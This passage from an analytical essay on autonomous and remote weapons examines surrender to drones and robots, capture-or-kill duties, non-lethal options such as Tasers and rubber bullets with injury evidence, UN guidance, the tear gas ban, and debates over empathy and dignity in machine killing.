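One reply is to agree on a surrender signal that machines can detect. Sparrow finds electronic "surrender beacons" plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured units, but not for every infantryman, let alone every insurgent. If machines recognised only beacons, anyone without an active one would remain a target, including a soldier who had lost his and was trying to surrender. Beacons could still save lives as an extra signal, but machines would also have to recognise other signals, such as raised hands.

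Another reply is for the machine to hold fire by default. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sparrow helped to found, proposes that a system delay its attack whenever a person has time to decide, until urgent safety reasons force an automatic response. ICRAC (2018) would never allow autonomous attacks on people. Sparrow points out that the machine would need permission before every attack, because it could not detect which surrenders it had missed. It would then be useless when jamming cut its link to the operator, and the ability to work without that link is one of the main reasons to build an autonomous weapon. Holding fire by default protects people who surrender, but armies under pressure have a strong incentive to turn that setting off.

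Militaries could also restrict such weapons to attacking objects. The American Captor mine was designed to attack only submerged submarines, so it was very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered. John Canning, an early participant in the US debate, proposed machines that would attack weapons rather than the people holding them. But a shot powerful enough to disable a tank's gun may kill the crew, and a machine barred from targeting humans may still hit a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender. Surrender is easier to recognise in tank crews than in infantry, however, because crews usually turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank. Sparrow thinks a robot might recognise these signs.

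### Soldiers who surrendered to drones

People have surrendered to drones since at least 1991, when Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled to an American Pioneer drone flying low over them. Ground troops later took them prisoner.

Ukraine turned surrender to drones into a procedure in 2022. Under its "I Want to Live" project, a Russian soldier contacts a hotline or chatbot and receives a meeting place. When a drone appears, he raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then leads him to Ukrainian troops. According to Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), the defence ministry counted 1.2 million inquiries in the first months, but it was unclear how many soldiers had surrendered. The ministry had posted a video confirming one case.

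In Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier surrendered to a drone without prior arrangement. He had been running through a trench from assault drones, and a Ukrainian drone carrying explosives was ready to kill him when he threw his weapon aside, raised his hands and gestured to the camera. The pilot dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he did. McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych report in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* that the pilot "felt sorry for him". CNN saw only edited footage, and journalists interviewed the prisoner with a guard present. Ukrinform's *Russian soldier surrenders to Ukraine’s drone near Bakhmut* adds the commander's claim that other Russians fired at the man as he left.

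The pilot described his decision as mercy, but the law may have required it. Under the US military manual, surrender protects someone only if the other side can feasibly accept it. During the second Iraq war, a US military lawyer advised an Apache helicopter crew that two insurgents could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. On that view, the man in Bakhmut remained a lawful target until Ukrainian soldiers captured him. Jasutis and colleagues reply that Article 41 contains no such condition. *Articles of War* argues that feasibility depends on the circumstances, and compares the operator of a drone guiding someone who is surrendering to a lone infantryman sent to collect prisoners. This is more convincing than a blanket rule about aircraft, because such an operator can see the surrender signal, answer it and lead the person away.

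By 2026, soldiers were also surrendering to armed ground robots. Kohlmaier's *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (2026) describes a video from near Pokrovsk in which three men, one of them bleeding, walk towards a robot with a machine gun, take off their equipment and lie down. The robot's manufacturer published the video, which nobody has independently verified. Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre* reports that the company's research director suspected Ukrainian soldiers were nearby. In B1 TV's *Războiul viitorului. Doi soldați ruși s-au predat unor roboți ucraineni*, a Ukrainian commander claims that remotely controlled machines captured a position and two prisoners without firing a shot. Russia reports similar events. According to РИА Новости's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), a Russian drone guided a stranded Ukrainian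 soldier to Russian lines in June.

Ukraine makes the largest claim, that it captured more than 250 Russians after an operation with ground robots and explosive-laden vehicles. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* that they could not verify the claim. The video shows human captors guarding the prisoners.

These cases make it hard to argue that nobody can surrender to a machine. They do not refute Sparrow, because none of the accounts describes software recognising a surrender. Agreeing the procedure in advance, where that happened, also removed most of the ambiguity. In Bakhmut, a person had to interpret a stranger's gestures. Armies also have little reason to publish footage of surrenders they ignored. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) lists attacks on people who have clearly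 expressed an intention to surrender among the typical violations involving unmanned systems.

### Capture or kill

Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must ever try to capture a fighter who has not surrendered. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on participation in hostilities holds that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. Its example is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who phones targeting information to an attacking air force. If the side under attack firmly controls the area and its soldiers can arrest him without extra risk to themselves or bystanders, they should not kill him.

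W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the ICRC's expert meetings, attacked the guidance in 2010. He argued that it imported police standards into war without the agreement of states, and that soldiers in combat cannot be expected to choose the least harmful means. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, defended a limited duty of this kind in 2013, relying partly on the negotiating records of Additional Protocol I. Michael Schmitt replied that the existing law of war contains no such duty.

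The central question is whether military necessity limits each individual killing or is already built into the general rules. Jasutis and colleagues explain that necessity once meant using only measures indispensable for winning the war, but was defined so broadly that it came to permit almost anything. Parks and Schmitt hold that the general rules already account for necessity, and the US military manual has the same position. Israel's Supreme Court, however, held in 2006 that soldiers should not kill a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if they can arrest him instead, though it accepted that an arrest may be too dangerous. Parks and Schmitt are therefore more persuasive about open combat, and the ICRC and Goodman about occupied territory, where soldiers already do police work.

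If the limited duty exists, robots would make it apply more often, because sending a robot to make the capture puts fewer of an army's own people at risk. But a flying drone cannot detain anyone, so unless ground troops or a suitable robot are close by, the operator still has to choose between killing the target and letting him go.

### Lawful targets that soldiers spared

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collects soldiers' stories about enemies they did not want to shoot. Robert Graves, while sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Walzer takes this reluctance seriously but does not conclude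 that shooting would break the rules of war.

A machine coded to follow only the law would have to establish that the bather belongs to the enemy's army. He has no uniform on, so it would have to infer this from his position behind enemy lines. It would need a further rule to spare him. A rule that protects naked people would not cover Orwell's man, while one that protects everyone unarmed and unaware would cover most soldiers who are sleeping, eating or washing. Alternatively, the designer could give the enemy's life some weight, which the law of war does not require, and have the machine compare it with the harm the man might do later, which depends on battles that have not happened yet.

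Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recalls in *Army of None* (2018) that his sniper team was hiding on a mountain in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked a long loop around them with two goats, glancing at them repeatedly. She was scouting for the Taliban. The team heard chirping and thought she was whistling at the goats, but later realised it was her radio. Fighters soon arrived. Scharre believes the law would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it.

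His legal view is arguable. Passing on a unit's position for an imminent attack can count as direct participation in hostilities, and under the ICRC's guidance even young children can lose protection this way. But the team did not yet know about the radio, and the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. To decide the legal question, a machine would have to connect the girl's route, the sound and the coming attack. If the ICRC is right about necessity, the machine would also have to estimate whether the team could stop her without killing her.

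Scharre suggests that a robot built to attack every lawful target would have killed the girl. This is true only if its designers require every attack that the law permits. Heller argues that people have made the decision to kill because they set the targeting rules that an autonomous weapon carries out. Those people could also forbid attacks on anyone who appears to be a child. This rule would be much easier to code than mercy for the bather because it needs an estimate of age but no model of the girl's mind. However, an enemy who discovered the rule could send more children.

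### Can a machine afford to fire second?

Arkin argues that a robot does not have to protect itself when it is unsure of a target, so it can follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and accept risks on behalf of civilians. A machine that fired only at people who were already attacking would spare the bather and the girl without inferring anything about them. The law of war does not require this much restraint, but an army could adopt it as policy.

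The girl's case also shows that the argument is weakest when a robot is protecting people. Her report endangered a team of men, so if a robot had been guarding them, more than its hardware would have been at stake. The same applies when a robot holds a position. Kohlmaier describes one, priced at about 25,000 euros, that guarded a crossroads for six weeks. If it had waited for the enemy to shoot first, soldiers could have walked past it and attacked the troops behind. The first shot may also disable a robot before it can fire back.

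Sparrow expects that enemy troops would quickly learn to stop firing whenever such a machine came within range, as they would be entitled to do. The machine would still be useful for suppressing their fire, but it could not attack a unit that was moving into position.

Feigned surrender is a more serious problem. In 2003, Iraqis who pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes, and American soldiers became more likely to shoot anyone who surrendered in the wrong way. In 2001, Sri Lanka's army chief said the Tamil Tigers hid suicide bombers among people who were surrendering, so few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners. A robot reduces this danger. According to Antena 3, the manufacturer's research director told Business Insider that a prisoner who detonates a grenade beside the robot only "destroys some metal". Soldiers who do not fear a trick have less reason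 to shoot people who are really surrendering.

A false surrender can still help fighters even if it kills nobody. They could raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. They lose their protection as soon as they resume fighting, so an army can counter this by watching them until troops arrive, but small drones cannot stay in the air for long. Sparrow adds that if no unit is near enough to take the men prisoner, they may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Firing second therefore works best where troops are close enough to collect prisoners but out of range of the enemy's first shot.

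## Non-lethal options and what they change

If a robot's builders let it choose only between firing and holding fire, no change to the weights will let it de-escalate. In the invented army checkpoint example, adding the option to warn reduced the expected loss with the same weights.

### What a machine can do instead of shooting

A non-lethal option is any action short of deadly force. Seven are realistic for a robot or drone, and each needs different equipment.

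1. *Wait.* The machine needs enough battery to stay, which small drones often lack, and sensors that keep the person in view and register any change in the danger.
2. *Warn.* It needs a loudspeaker and the right language. It also has to work out whether the person heard and has had time to respond.
3. *Use light or sound.* Lamps, sirens and dazzling lasers are cheap, but a laser that only dazzles at 200 metres may injure an eye at ten, so the machine has to measure distance. A 1995 treaty bans lasers designed to blind people permanently.
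4. *Block.* A ground robot can park in a doorway. It needs enough weight to stay there and contact sensors so that it does not crush anyone.
5. *Withdraw.* It needs a clear route, and it has to know whether anyone behind it depends on its protection.
6. *Call a person.* This takes a working link, an operator with time to look, and a reliable estimate of the machine's own uncertainty, so that it asks when it should.
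7. *Use a less-lethal weapon*, such as a stun device, pepper spray or a rubber bullet. The machine needs to know the distance, which part of the body it will hit, who is standing behind, and ideally whether the person is a child or is ill.

If the machine has misjudged an innocent person, the first six options usually only frighten or delay that person, but a rubber bullet can destroy an eye.

Giving a machine more non-lethal options can lead it to use more force. Suppose a man sits in a doorway and refuses to move but threatens nobody. Talking him out takes 40 minutes, and the designer has counted each minute of delay as a harm of 0.002, or 0.08 in total. Shooting him counts as 1. A machine that can only talk or shoot will talk. If it also has a stun device, with a harm of 0.05 for the pain and the risk of a fall, it will stun him. These numbers are invented, but any rule that counts delay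 as a harm can behave this way. Police rules would forbid the shock because the man endangers no one.

### Rubber bullets

The name "less-lethal" is accurate, since these weapons sometimes kill. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 26 studies of people injured by rubber bullets, plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar projectiles. Of the 1,984 people in these studies, 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities, mostly loss of sight.

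The studies mostly counted people who were hurt badly enough to come to a doctor's attention, so these figures do not give the risk of a single shot. One study covered 17 people, all of whom died, and another covered 154, all with permanent disabilities. Without those two studies, the share who died falls from 3% to 2%, and the share with permanent disabilities from 15% to 8%. Bullets containing metal caused 237 of the 300 disabilities, so the figures may overstate the danger of modern foam rounds. Haar and colleagues did not attempt a combined statistical estimate because the studies differed too much.

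The clearest result is that the harm depends on where the projectile lands. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 ended in permanent blindness, while only seven of 738 injuries to arms and legs led to a permanent disability. A machine may aim better because it can hold a launcher steady and measure the distance exactly, while officers in a moving crowd often misjudge it. But many of these projectiles have a broad surface that slows them down in flight and makes their path unpredictable. They can kill at close range, and at long range they can miss even with better aiming software. Such software helps even less with weapons that fire several projectiles at once, which cause most of the eye injuries according to *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*.

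Gas is also difficult to control because it affects everyone in the room. A companion review, *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017), covered 5,131 people injured by tear gas or pepper spray. Two died and about 60 had permanent disabilities.

### Stun devices

A stun device such as the Taser fires two darts on wires and passes a current between them, which makes the muscles contract so that the person cannot control their body. The best recent comparison with other kinds of force is *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025), which combined 19 articles on real police incidents, mostly American, to calculate how often each kind of force injured the person it was used on.

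| Kind of force | Injury rate, all studies | Injury rate, higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20% | 6% |
| Stun device | 25% | 27% |
| Baton | 30% | 41% |
| Police dog | 43% | 96% |
| Physical force | 59% | 31% |

The averages combine widely varying injury rates. Individual studies of stun devices reported rates from 0 to 76%, partly because they disagreed on whether a dart puncture counts as an injury. Most of the recorded injuries were mild. Officers also choose different kinds of force for different people, so a low injury rate may be due to the weapon or to easier arrests. Nielsen and colleagues themselves call the evidence weak. It supports the claim that stun devices injure people less often than batons or dogs, but not much more.

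Laboratory results look better. In *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*, Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies and found no evidence of harm to health, but warned that most participants were fit and that the results probably do not represent real arrests. People shocked by police in the street may have heart disease or have taken cocaine, and they may fall onto concrete.

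Stun devices also often fail. *When Tasers Fail* (APM Reports, 2019) found that officers in some large American departments rated their Tasers effective as little as 55% of the time. It also reviewed nearly 3,000 fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2017 and found 258 in which a Taser had first failed to subdue the person. In 106 of these cases, the person became more violent after the shock. The shock may not have caused the violence, since someone already about to attack might have done so anyway. But a designer who assumes a stun device always works will badly overestimate it, and the machine needs a plan for when the darts miss.

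### Do they replace gunfire or talking?

Officers with stun devices can use them where they would otherwise have fired a gun, as supporters argue, but also where they would otherwise have kept talking, as critics argue. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) describes an officer who weighs the time an arrest will take, the risk of injury to herself and the suspect, and the chance of discipline. Without a stun device, she talks to people who resist a little, grapples with those who resist more, and draws a gun on the most dangerous. With one, she may use it instead of a gun because it is less likely to kill, instead of grappling because it is safer for her, or instead of talking because it is quicker.

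Some evidence suggests that officers who carry Tasers are less likely to use their firearms. Ba and Grogger report a training exercise by Sousa and colleagues in which 32 officers had a Taser and 32 did not. Seventeen officers without Tasers used their firearms against a potentially lethal opponent, compared with seven officers with Tasers. In *Technological innovation and police officers' understanding and use of force*, based on fieldwork in three American departments, officers said they had held back from shooting because they had a Taser. They also used it to threaten people, which left no physical trace and could easily be missing from official statistics.

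Field results are less encouraging. In March 2010, Chicago issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers, having previously given them mainly to sergeants and field training officers. Ba and Grogger compared how the two groups' use of force changed. Taser use rose sharply, but other kinds of force fell little at first. After retraining in 2012, Tasers replaced more of both the milder and the more severe kinds. Injuries to police fell, but injuries to civilians did not. The follow-up paper, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), again found no fall in the use of guns. Police shootings are rare, so the study could have missed a modest reduction, though probably not a large one.

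A randomised trial in the City of London, reported in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, tested the critics' claim more directly by comparing shifts with and without Taser-carrying officers between June 2016 and June 2017. Officers with Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without them, and unequipped colleagues on the Taser shifts used it 19% more often. Officers drew a Taser only nine times and fired it twice, according to The Independent's *Police officers armed with Tasers more likely to be attacked*. The extra force was therefore mostly of other kinds, and the University of Cambridge notes that the count included handcuffing. Ariel attributes the increase to suspects becoming more aggressive when they see a weapon and officers then responding more forcefully.

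The trial also recorded twice as many assaults on officers during Taser shifts, but the counts were only six and three. If Tasers made no difference and both groups of shifts were equally risky, at least six of the nine assaults would still fall in Taser shifts about a quarter of the time. PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* reports that the Police Federation, which represents officers, objected that the City force is small and unusual. That is a good reason not to apply the 48% figure to other cities, but it does not explain why force rose in this one.

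Stun devices can reduce injuries per incident while total injuries rise, if police use force more often. In three of the four studies that Nielsen and colleagues found on the introduction of stun devices, injuries to suspects were 30 to 78% lower, but most such research measures injuries per incident. If a department goes from 40 injuries in 100 incidents to 50 injuries in 200, its injury rate falls from 40% to 25% even though more people are injured. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in the year before it introduced Tasers and 469 in the year after, although other changes may have contributed to the increase.

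Training officers in how to talk is also an alternative to giving them a new weapon. In a randomised trial in an English police force, conflict-management training reduced the use of force without making officers more likely to get hurt, according to King's College London's *Police use of force study finds significant reductions through new training*.

None of these studies involved robots, which can let officers stay out of range. When they do, and nobody else is in danger, they would rarely have lawful grounds to shoot, so a stun device on the robot is more likely to replace waiting than gunfire. The supporters' argument is much stronger when a gunman is already shooting at people, because the realistic alternatives then are shooting the gunman or letting more people get hurt.

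### Stun drones and school drones

Axon, which makes the Taser, announced plans in June 2022 to station small drones with stun devices inside schools, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, promised that a person would make every decision to use force. A few weeks earlier, the company's AI ethics board had voted eight to four against even a limited trial with police. Axon paused the project after a public outcry, and nine members of the ethics board resigned.

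Smith's promise addressed the objection that a machine might choose to shock someone, but not the objections that the drone might not work or that police would find everyday uses for it. The drone also has to keep the person down until officers arrive, but an ordinary Taser shock lasts five seconds.

Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, tested shocks of about 20 to 30 seconds, with drones as one intended use. Fourteen volunteers from an Axon training course each received $500 and a stun device for taking part. The researchers found small puncture wounds but no burns. They had placed the darts on the lower body by hand and examined only the electrical effects on the skin. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a long shock would affect a frightened person with two darts in the chest, and none about whether a drone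 can hit a running target.

Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, has revived the idea of armed drones in schools, but without the stun device. People would fly its drones remotely to distract an attacker, crash into him or spray him with an irritant. The company planned pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which opposes them. The EFF argues that drones could provoke a gunman, hurt bystanders, or draw his fire towards children fleeing behind them. It also points out that the public demonstrations used stationary mannequins in tidy surroundings.

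A gunman who is shooting at a drone may not be shooting at a child, which weakens the objection about provocation. The lack of realistic tests is a more serious problem. The scheme depends on the impact stopping a man with a rifle, and crashing a drone into a mannequin shows only that the pilot can steer.

### Turrets in the West Bank

The Associated Press reported in November 2022 that Israel had installed remotely operated turrets in Hebron and the al-Aroub refugee camp, both in the occupied West Bank. The turrets could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software from the Israeli company Smart Shooter tracked targets, and a soldier decided whether to fire. The company said its technology reduced casualties by making shots more accurate. The army said it was testing the Hebron system for dispersing crowds.

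Accuracy is an advantage with sponge rounds because a hit on the leg is much less dangerous than one on the face. But a turret above a street also makes force available all day, at almost no risk to the person using it. Finding out whether the turret replaced live fire or only added to the use of gas would require counts of both from before and after it was installed, and no such counts are public.

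### What UN guidance says about remote force

The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) sets out general principles on force and guidance for specific weapons. The principles depend on the harm and danger involved, so they apply whether an officer or a robot uses the weapon. For rubber bullets, the guidance generally allows only direct fire at the lower abdomen or legs of a violent person, and only against an imminent threat of injury to an officer or a member of the public, so a threat to the robot alone would not justify firing.

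Two other UN texts explicitly address autonomy. In 2016, the special rapporteurs on assembly and on unlawful killings recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that need no meaningful human control, and using remotely controlled force only "with the greatest caution". In 2020, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police at assemblies must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force.

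The committee's wording does not cover a turret that picks its own targets for sponge rounds. US military policy has a similar gap, since it exempts some non-lethal autonomous systems from senior review. The 2016 recommendation is not limited in this way, but it is only advice. In practice, the main constraint is the necessity test, which a turret cannot satisfy if it cannot determine whether a shouted order would have been enough.

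### Why soldiers may not use tear gas

Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare, even against enemies they could lawfully shoot. The treaty covers riot-control agents, which are chemicals that quickly irritate or disable people but soon wear off. It does not cover rubber bullets, stun devices or loudspeakers.

One reason is the danger of escalation. A soldier who sees a cloud drifting towards his trench cannot tell tear gas from nerve agent, and his army may retaliate with something worse. Police use does not carry this risk because protesters have no chemical weapons. The other reason is that armies have used tear gas, harmless by itself, to help them kill. In Vietnam, American forces used it to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels and into gunfire. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition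 of Chemical Weapons have also found tear gas in samples from the front line in Ukraine.

A reasonable argument against so broad a ban is that if fighters hold hostages in a cellar, gas might save people whom grenades would kill. The United States has therefore claimed since 1975 that it may use riot-control agents to save lives in some defensive situations, such as rescue missions or when attackers use civilians as a screen. Other governments have objected that such exceptions would bring back the uncertainty the treaty was meant to remove.

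The legality of firing gas from a robot depends on how the gas is used. In an occupied town, an operator may be allowed to fire it at rioters who are throwing stones. If armed fighters then take over a house in the same street, using the same gas to force them out into gunfire would be illegal because it would be a method of warfare.

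## Empathy: must whoever decides to kill be able to feel?

An empathy-based rule need not involve feeling, but many opponents of autonomous weapons think a decision to kill requires feeling. They argue on practical grounds that machines without compassion will kill more people who should have lived. They also object on principle that being killed by something that cannot grasp the value of a life violates a person's dignity, even if the machine makes no mistakes.

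Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings until 2016, made both arguments. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he first considers whether such weapons can comply with the law ("can they do it?"), then adds dignity as a further concern.

### Compassion as a brake on killing

The practical argument runs as follows:

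1. People who could kill sometimes hold back because they feel for the person in front of them.
2. Machines feel nothing, so compassion will never stop them.
3. Nothing that engineers can build into a machine will do the same job.
4. Machines have no other advantage that saves at least as many lives.
5. So if machines replace people, more people will die who should have lived.

Critics rarely spell out the fourth premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

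Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that machines would lack "the instinctual human resistance to killing", which can protect people even where the law does not. It relies on a retired US Army Ranger's claim that many soldiers would rather die than overcome this resistance. Heyns wrote in 2013 that decisions over life and death may require "compassion and intuition", which humans, though fallible, at least might have.

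The philosopher Peter Asaro goes further and claims that the law of war explicitly requires compassion. Heller rightly answers that no rule obliges a soldier to spare a lawful target. Human rights law gives Asaro's claim a little more support. The UN Human Rights Committee has warned about weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" and said that states should not develop them unless their use would respect the right to life.

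In 2012, Human Rights Watch also argued that a soldier needs emotions to understand what another person is feeling, and so to judge that person's intentions. The study of boys with psychopathic tendencies counts against this, because it suggests that feeling for people and working out their thoughts are separate abilities. The organisation's other warning from 2012 is harder to dismiss. Dictators sometimes fall because their troops refuse to fire on a crowd, and autonomous weapons would fire if ordered to.

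### Replies to the practical argument

Fear and anger also lead people to kill. Arkin therefore sees an advantage in being able to design robots without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. Heyns conceded that autonomous weapons "would not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear". Removing all emotion saves lives only if panic and revenge kill more people than compassion saves. No one has reliable numbers. A massacre may leave bodies and witnesses, but there is usually no record of a soldier's decision not to shoot.

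Heller thinks the answer is clear anyway. He cites a project that lists 20 places where deliberate killings of civilians exceed 1,000 a year. But killing on this scale is often government policy, and unemotional machines would not stop a government that wants it. Heller replies that engineers could program the law of war into a weapon so that it never attacks anyone it classifies as a civilian, whatever its commander orders. In Arkin's design, changing these rules requires permission from two people. That requirement could stop an angry captain, but it could not stop a ruler who appoints both people.

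Heller also argues that combatants in modern war rarely have a chance to feel compassion for the people they attack. A bombardier at 25,000 feet cannot see the people below, and Heller says drone operators see little more than moving smudges. Ukraine's small drones have weakened this point. The pilot who spared a Russian soldier in Bakhmut felt sorry for him while watching him on a screen.

His point about mistakes is stronger. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. A soldier who mistakes a farmer for a bomber doesn't know he has an innocent person to pity. Compassion might make him check again, but at Afghan checkpoints soldiers' feelings also made them more suspicious.

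Heller's main criticism is that opponents compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. The criticism is less fair to Heyns, who himself called humans fallible. Human Rights Watch also admits that soldiers and police violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but argues that people can also uphold rights, and can understand and face the consequences when they don't, while machines can do neither. This may be true, but it does not show that machines would kill more people. It therefore supports the argument from dignity better than the practical one.

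Heller's own comparison is uneven too, because he compares real soldiers, whose failings researchers have studied for decades, with machines that he expects engineers to build eventually.

The psychologist Paul Bloom questions whether empathy makes people's decisions kinder. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight that falls on one person, often someone close or similar to us, and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment in which people read about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Those asked to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. In war, a soldier's comrades are the people most like him, and his feelings for a wounded friend may lead him to shoot a prisoner.

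Human Rights Watch maintains that fellow feeling crosses national and racial lines. This is compatible with Bloom's argument, which requires only that the feeling be weaker across those lines. Bloom objects to sharing another person's feelings, but he recommends compassion, by which he means caring about people without feeling their pain. His argument therefore does not refute the claim that compassion restrains killing, and it gives some support to a rule that weighs everyone's harm equally.

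In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) argues that law should apply to everyone impartially, and that people are too biased and tired to manage this, while machines could be free of both problems. He imagines a foreign government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will take revenge for old religious conflicts. Autonomous weapons that the government had programmed itself might spare more lives. MacIntosh admits that fallible people would write the program, but says they could take their time and have others check it for bias.

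Human Rights Watch replies that developers can pass on their biases through the program or the training data, and that operators may not understand why a system picked a target. Testers can check a program for bias more easily than a soldier, because they can show it thousands of pairs of images that differ only in skin colour, but any bias they miss will be in every copy of the program.

Mercy towards enemy soldiers can also lead to deaths. Heller retells a story from Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War. British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They argued about whether to kill him, then scared him away. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because he could now tell his friends where their trenches were. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who thinks soldiers must remain free not to pull the trigger, accepts that pity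 for a militia about to commit a massacre may be wrong, but he believes that mercy in other cases is unlikely to weaken an army.

Heller answers that this holds only as long as mercy is rare, which makes mercy difficult to program. A person can make an exception without turning it into a policy. If an army programmed its machines to spare every soldier who was unaware of them, mercy would become routine and the enemy could plan around it.

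The practical argument is most convincing where people can see whom they might kill and have time to think, such as at a protest or a siege. It is much weaker for long-range strikes, and it fails for weapons that only shoot down missiles.

### Killing as a question of dignity

The principled argument does not depend on how many people die:

1. Every person has a worth that does not depend on their usefulness to others, and anyone who kills must respect it.
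2. Respecting it requires whoever decides to kill to understand what a life is worth and what its loss means.
3. A machine cannot understand this.
4. In an autonomous attack, the machine decides.
5. So the attack violates the victim's dignity, even if he is a lawful target.

In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore have no power of life and death over people. Asaro argues that human beings "have access to the qualitative value of human life" because they are mortal and have experienced loss. Human Rights Watch objects that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to data points, even if it never makes an error.

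Heyns treated the question of whether machines should decide to kill as an "overriding consideration". If it is wrong in principle, no level of technical competence can justify using them, according to a summary of his report by Stop Killer Robots (2013), a coalition that campaigns against these weapons. He also thought the most offensive part of being killed by a machine was the loss of any hope of mercy, since nobody is there to hear an appeal.

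### Replies to the argument from dignity

Heller rejects the premise that the machine decides, because people set its targeting rules. The ICRC answers that the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when, and so does not intend each specific attack. Heller responds that the same is true of older weapons and tactics. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and soldiers have long fired into areas where they only suspect an enemy is present.

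Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, agrees that humans remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but considers this a reason to oppose such weapons, because people would have to take the blame for killings they could neither control nor reasonably predict. Heller's point therefore does not solve the problem. Heyns wanted a human to decide "afresh" each time. A commander who sends out a weapon to search for targets for an afternoon may understand what a life is worth, but he has not considered the particular person it finds.

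Another reply is that artillery and mines have no feelings either. People killed by a B-52's bombs are as anonymous to its crew as any target of an autonomous weapon. In "signature strikes", American drone operators have attacked groups of men whose behaviour looked suspicious but whose names they did not know. If killing without regard for the individual violates dignity, much of modern warfare does too.

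Some critics may accept this. Others can point out that a gun crew fires at a particular place for a reason someone has just considered, and that a crew member can refuse. Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison, because nobody chooses who steps on one. Heller says that weapons with general targets have long been used without ethical objection, but his examples are a torpedo and a mine for attacking submarines. More than 160 states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They objected mainly to the harm to civilians, so the treaty does not prove the argument from dignity, but it does show that anti-personnel mines have met ethical objections.

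People who kill often give no thought to the value of a life. Soldiers in a firefight are mostly trying to survive, and one American drone pilot described his work as "like a video game". If dignity requires the killer to consider his victim's worth, many ordinary killings in war violate it. If it requires only that he be able to, critics have to explain how that ability benefits a victim when the killer never uses it. Their best answer is that we can demand that a person use it and blame him if he doesn't. We can't sensibly blame a machine, but we can blame the people who launched it, so the argument again depends on whether their earlier decision is enough to respect the victim's dignity.

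Victims might also care who kills them. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people fear being killed by drones more than being killed by soldiers. As Heller notes, those drones had human operators, and someone under fire usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. MacIntosh has suggested in other work that a human killer may even be worse, because the victim knows that the killer could take pity on him and will not.

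The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander of the aircraft might in principle be merciful. That possibility makes a negligible difference to the people being bombed. But a man who faces a police officer in a doorway can plead, explain himself or put down his knife, and the officer may respond.

The empathy argument also has more legal support in policing than in war. The law of war allows attacks based on a person's status alone, so it does not require the understanding that the argument calls for. In policing, the law requires somebody to consider the particular person and what he is doing, though it does not require them to feel anything.

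Sharkey (2018) points out that writers also mean different things by dignity. The killer's attitude matters if dignity means that nobody may treat a person as a mere object. But if it means that people should be able to live in safety and with respect, a weapon that halved civilian deaths might serve dignity better than the soldiers it replaced.

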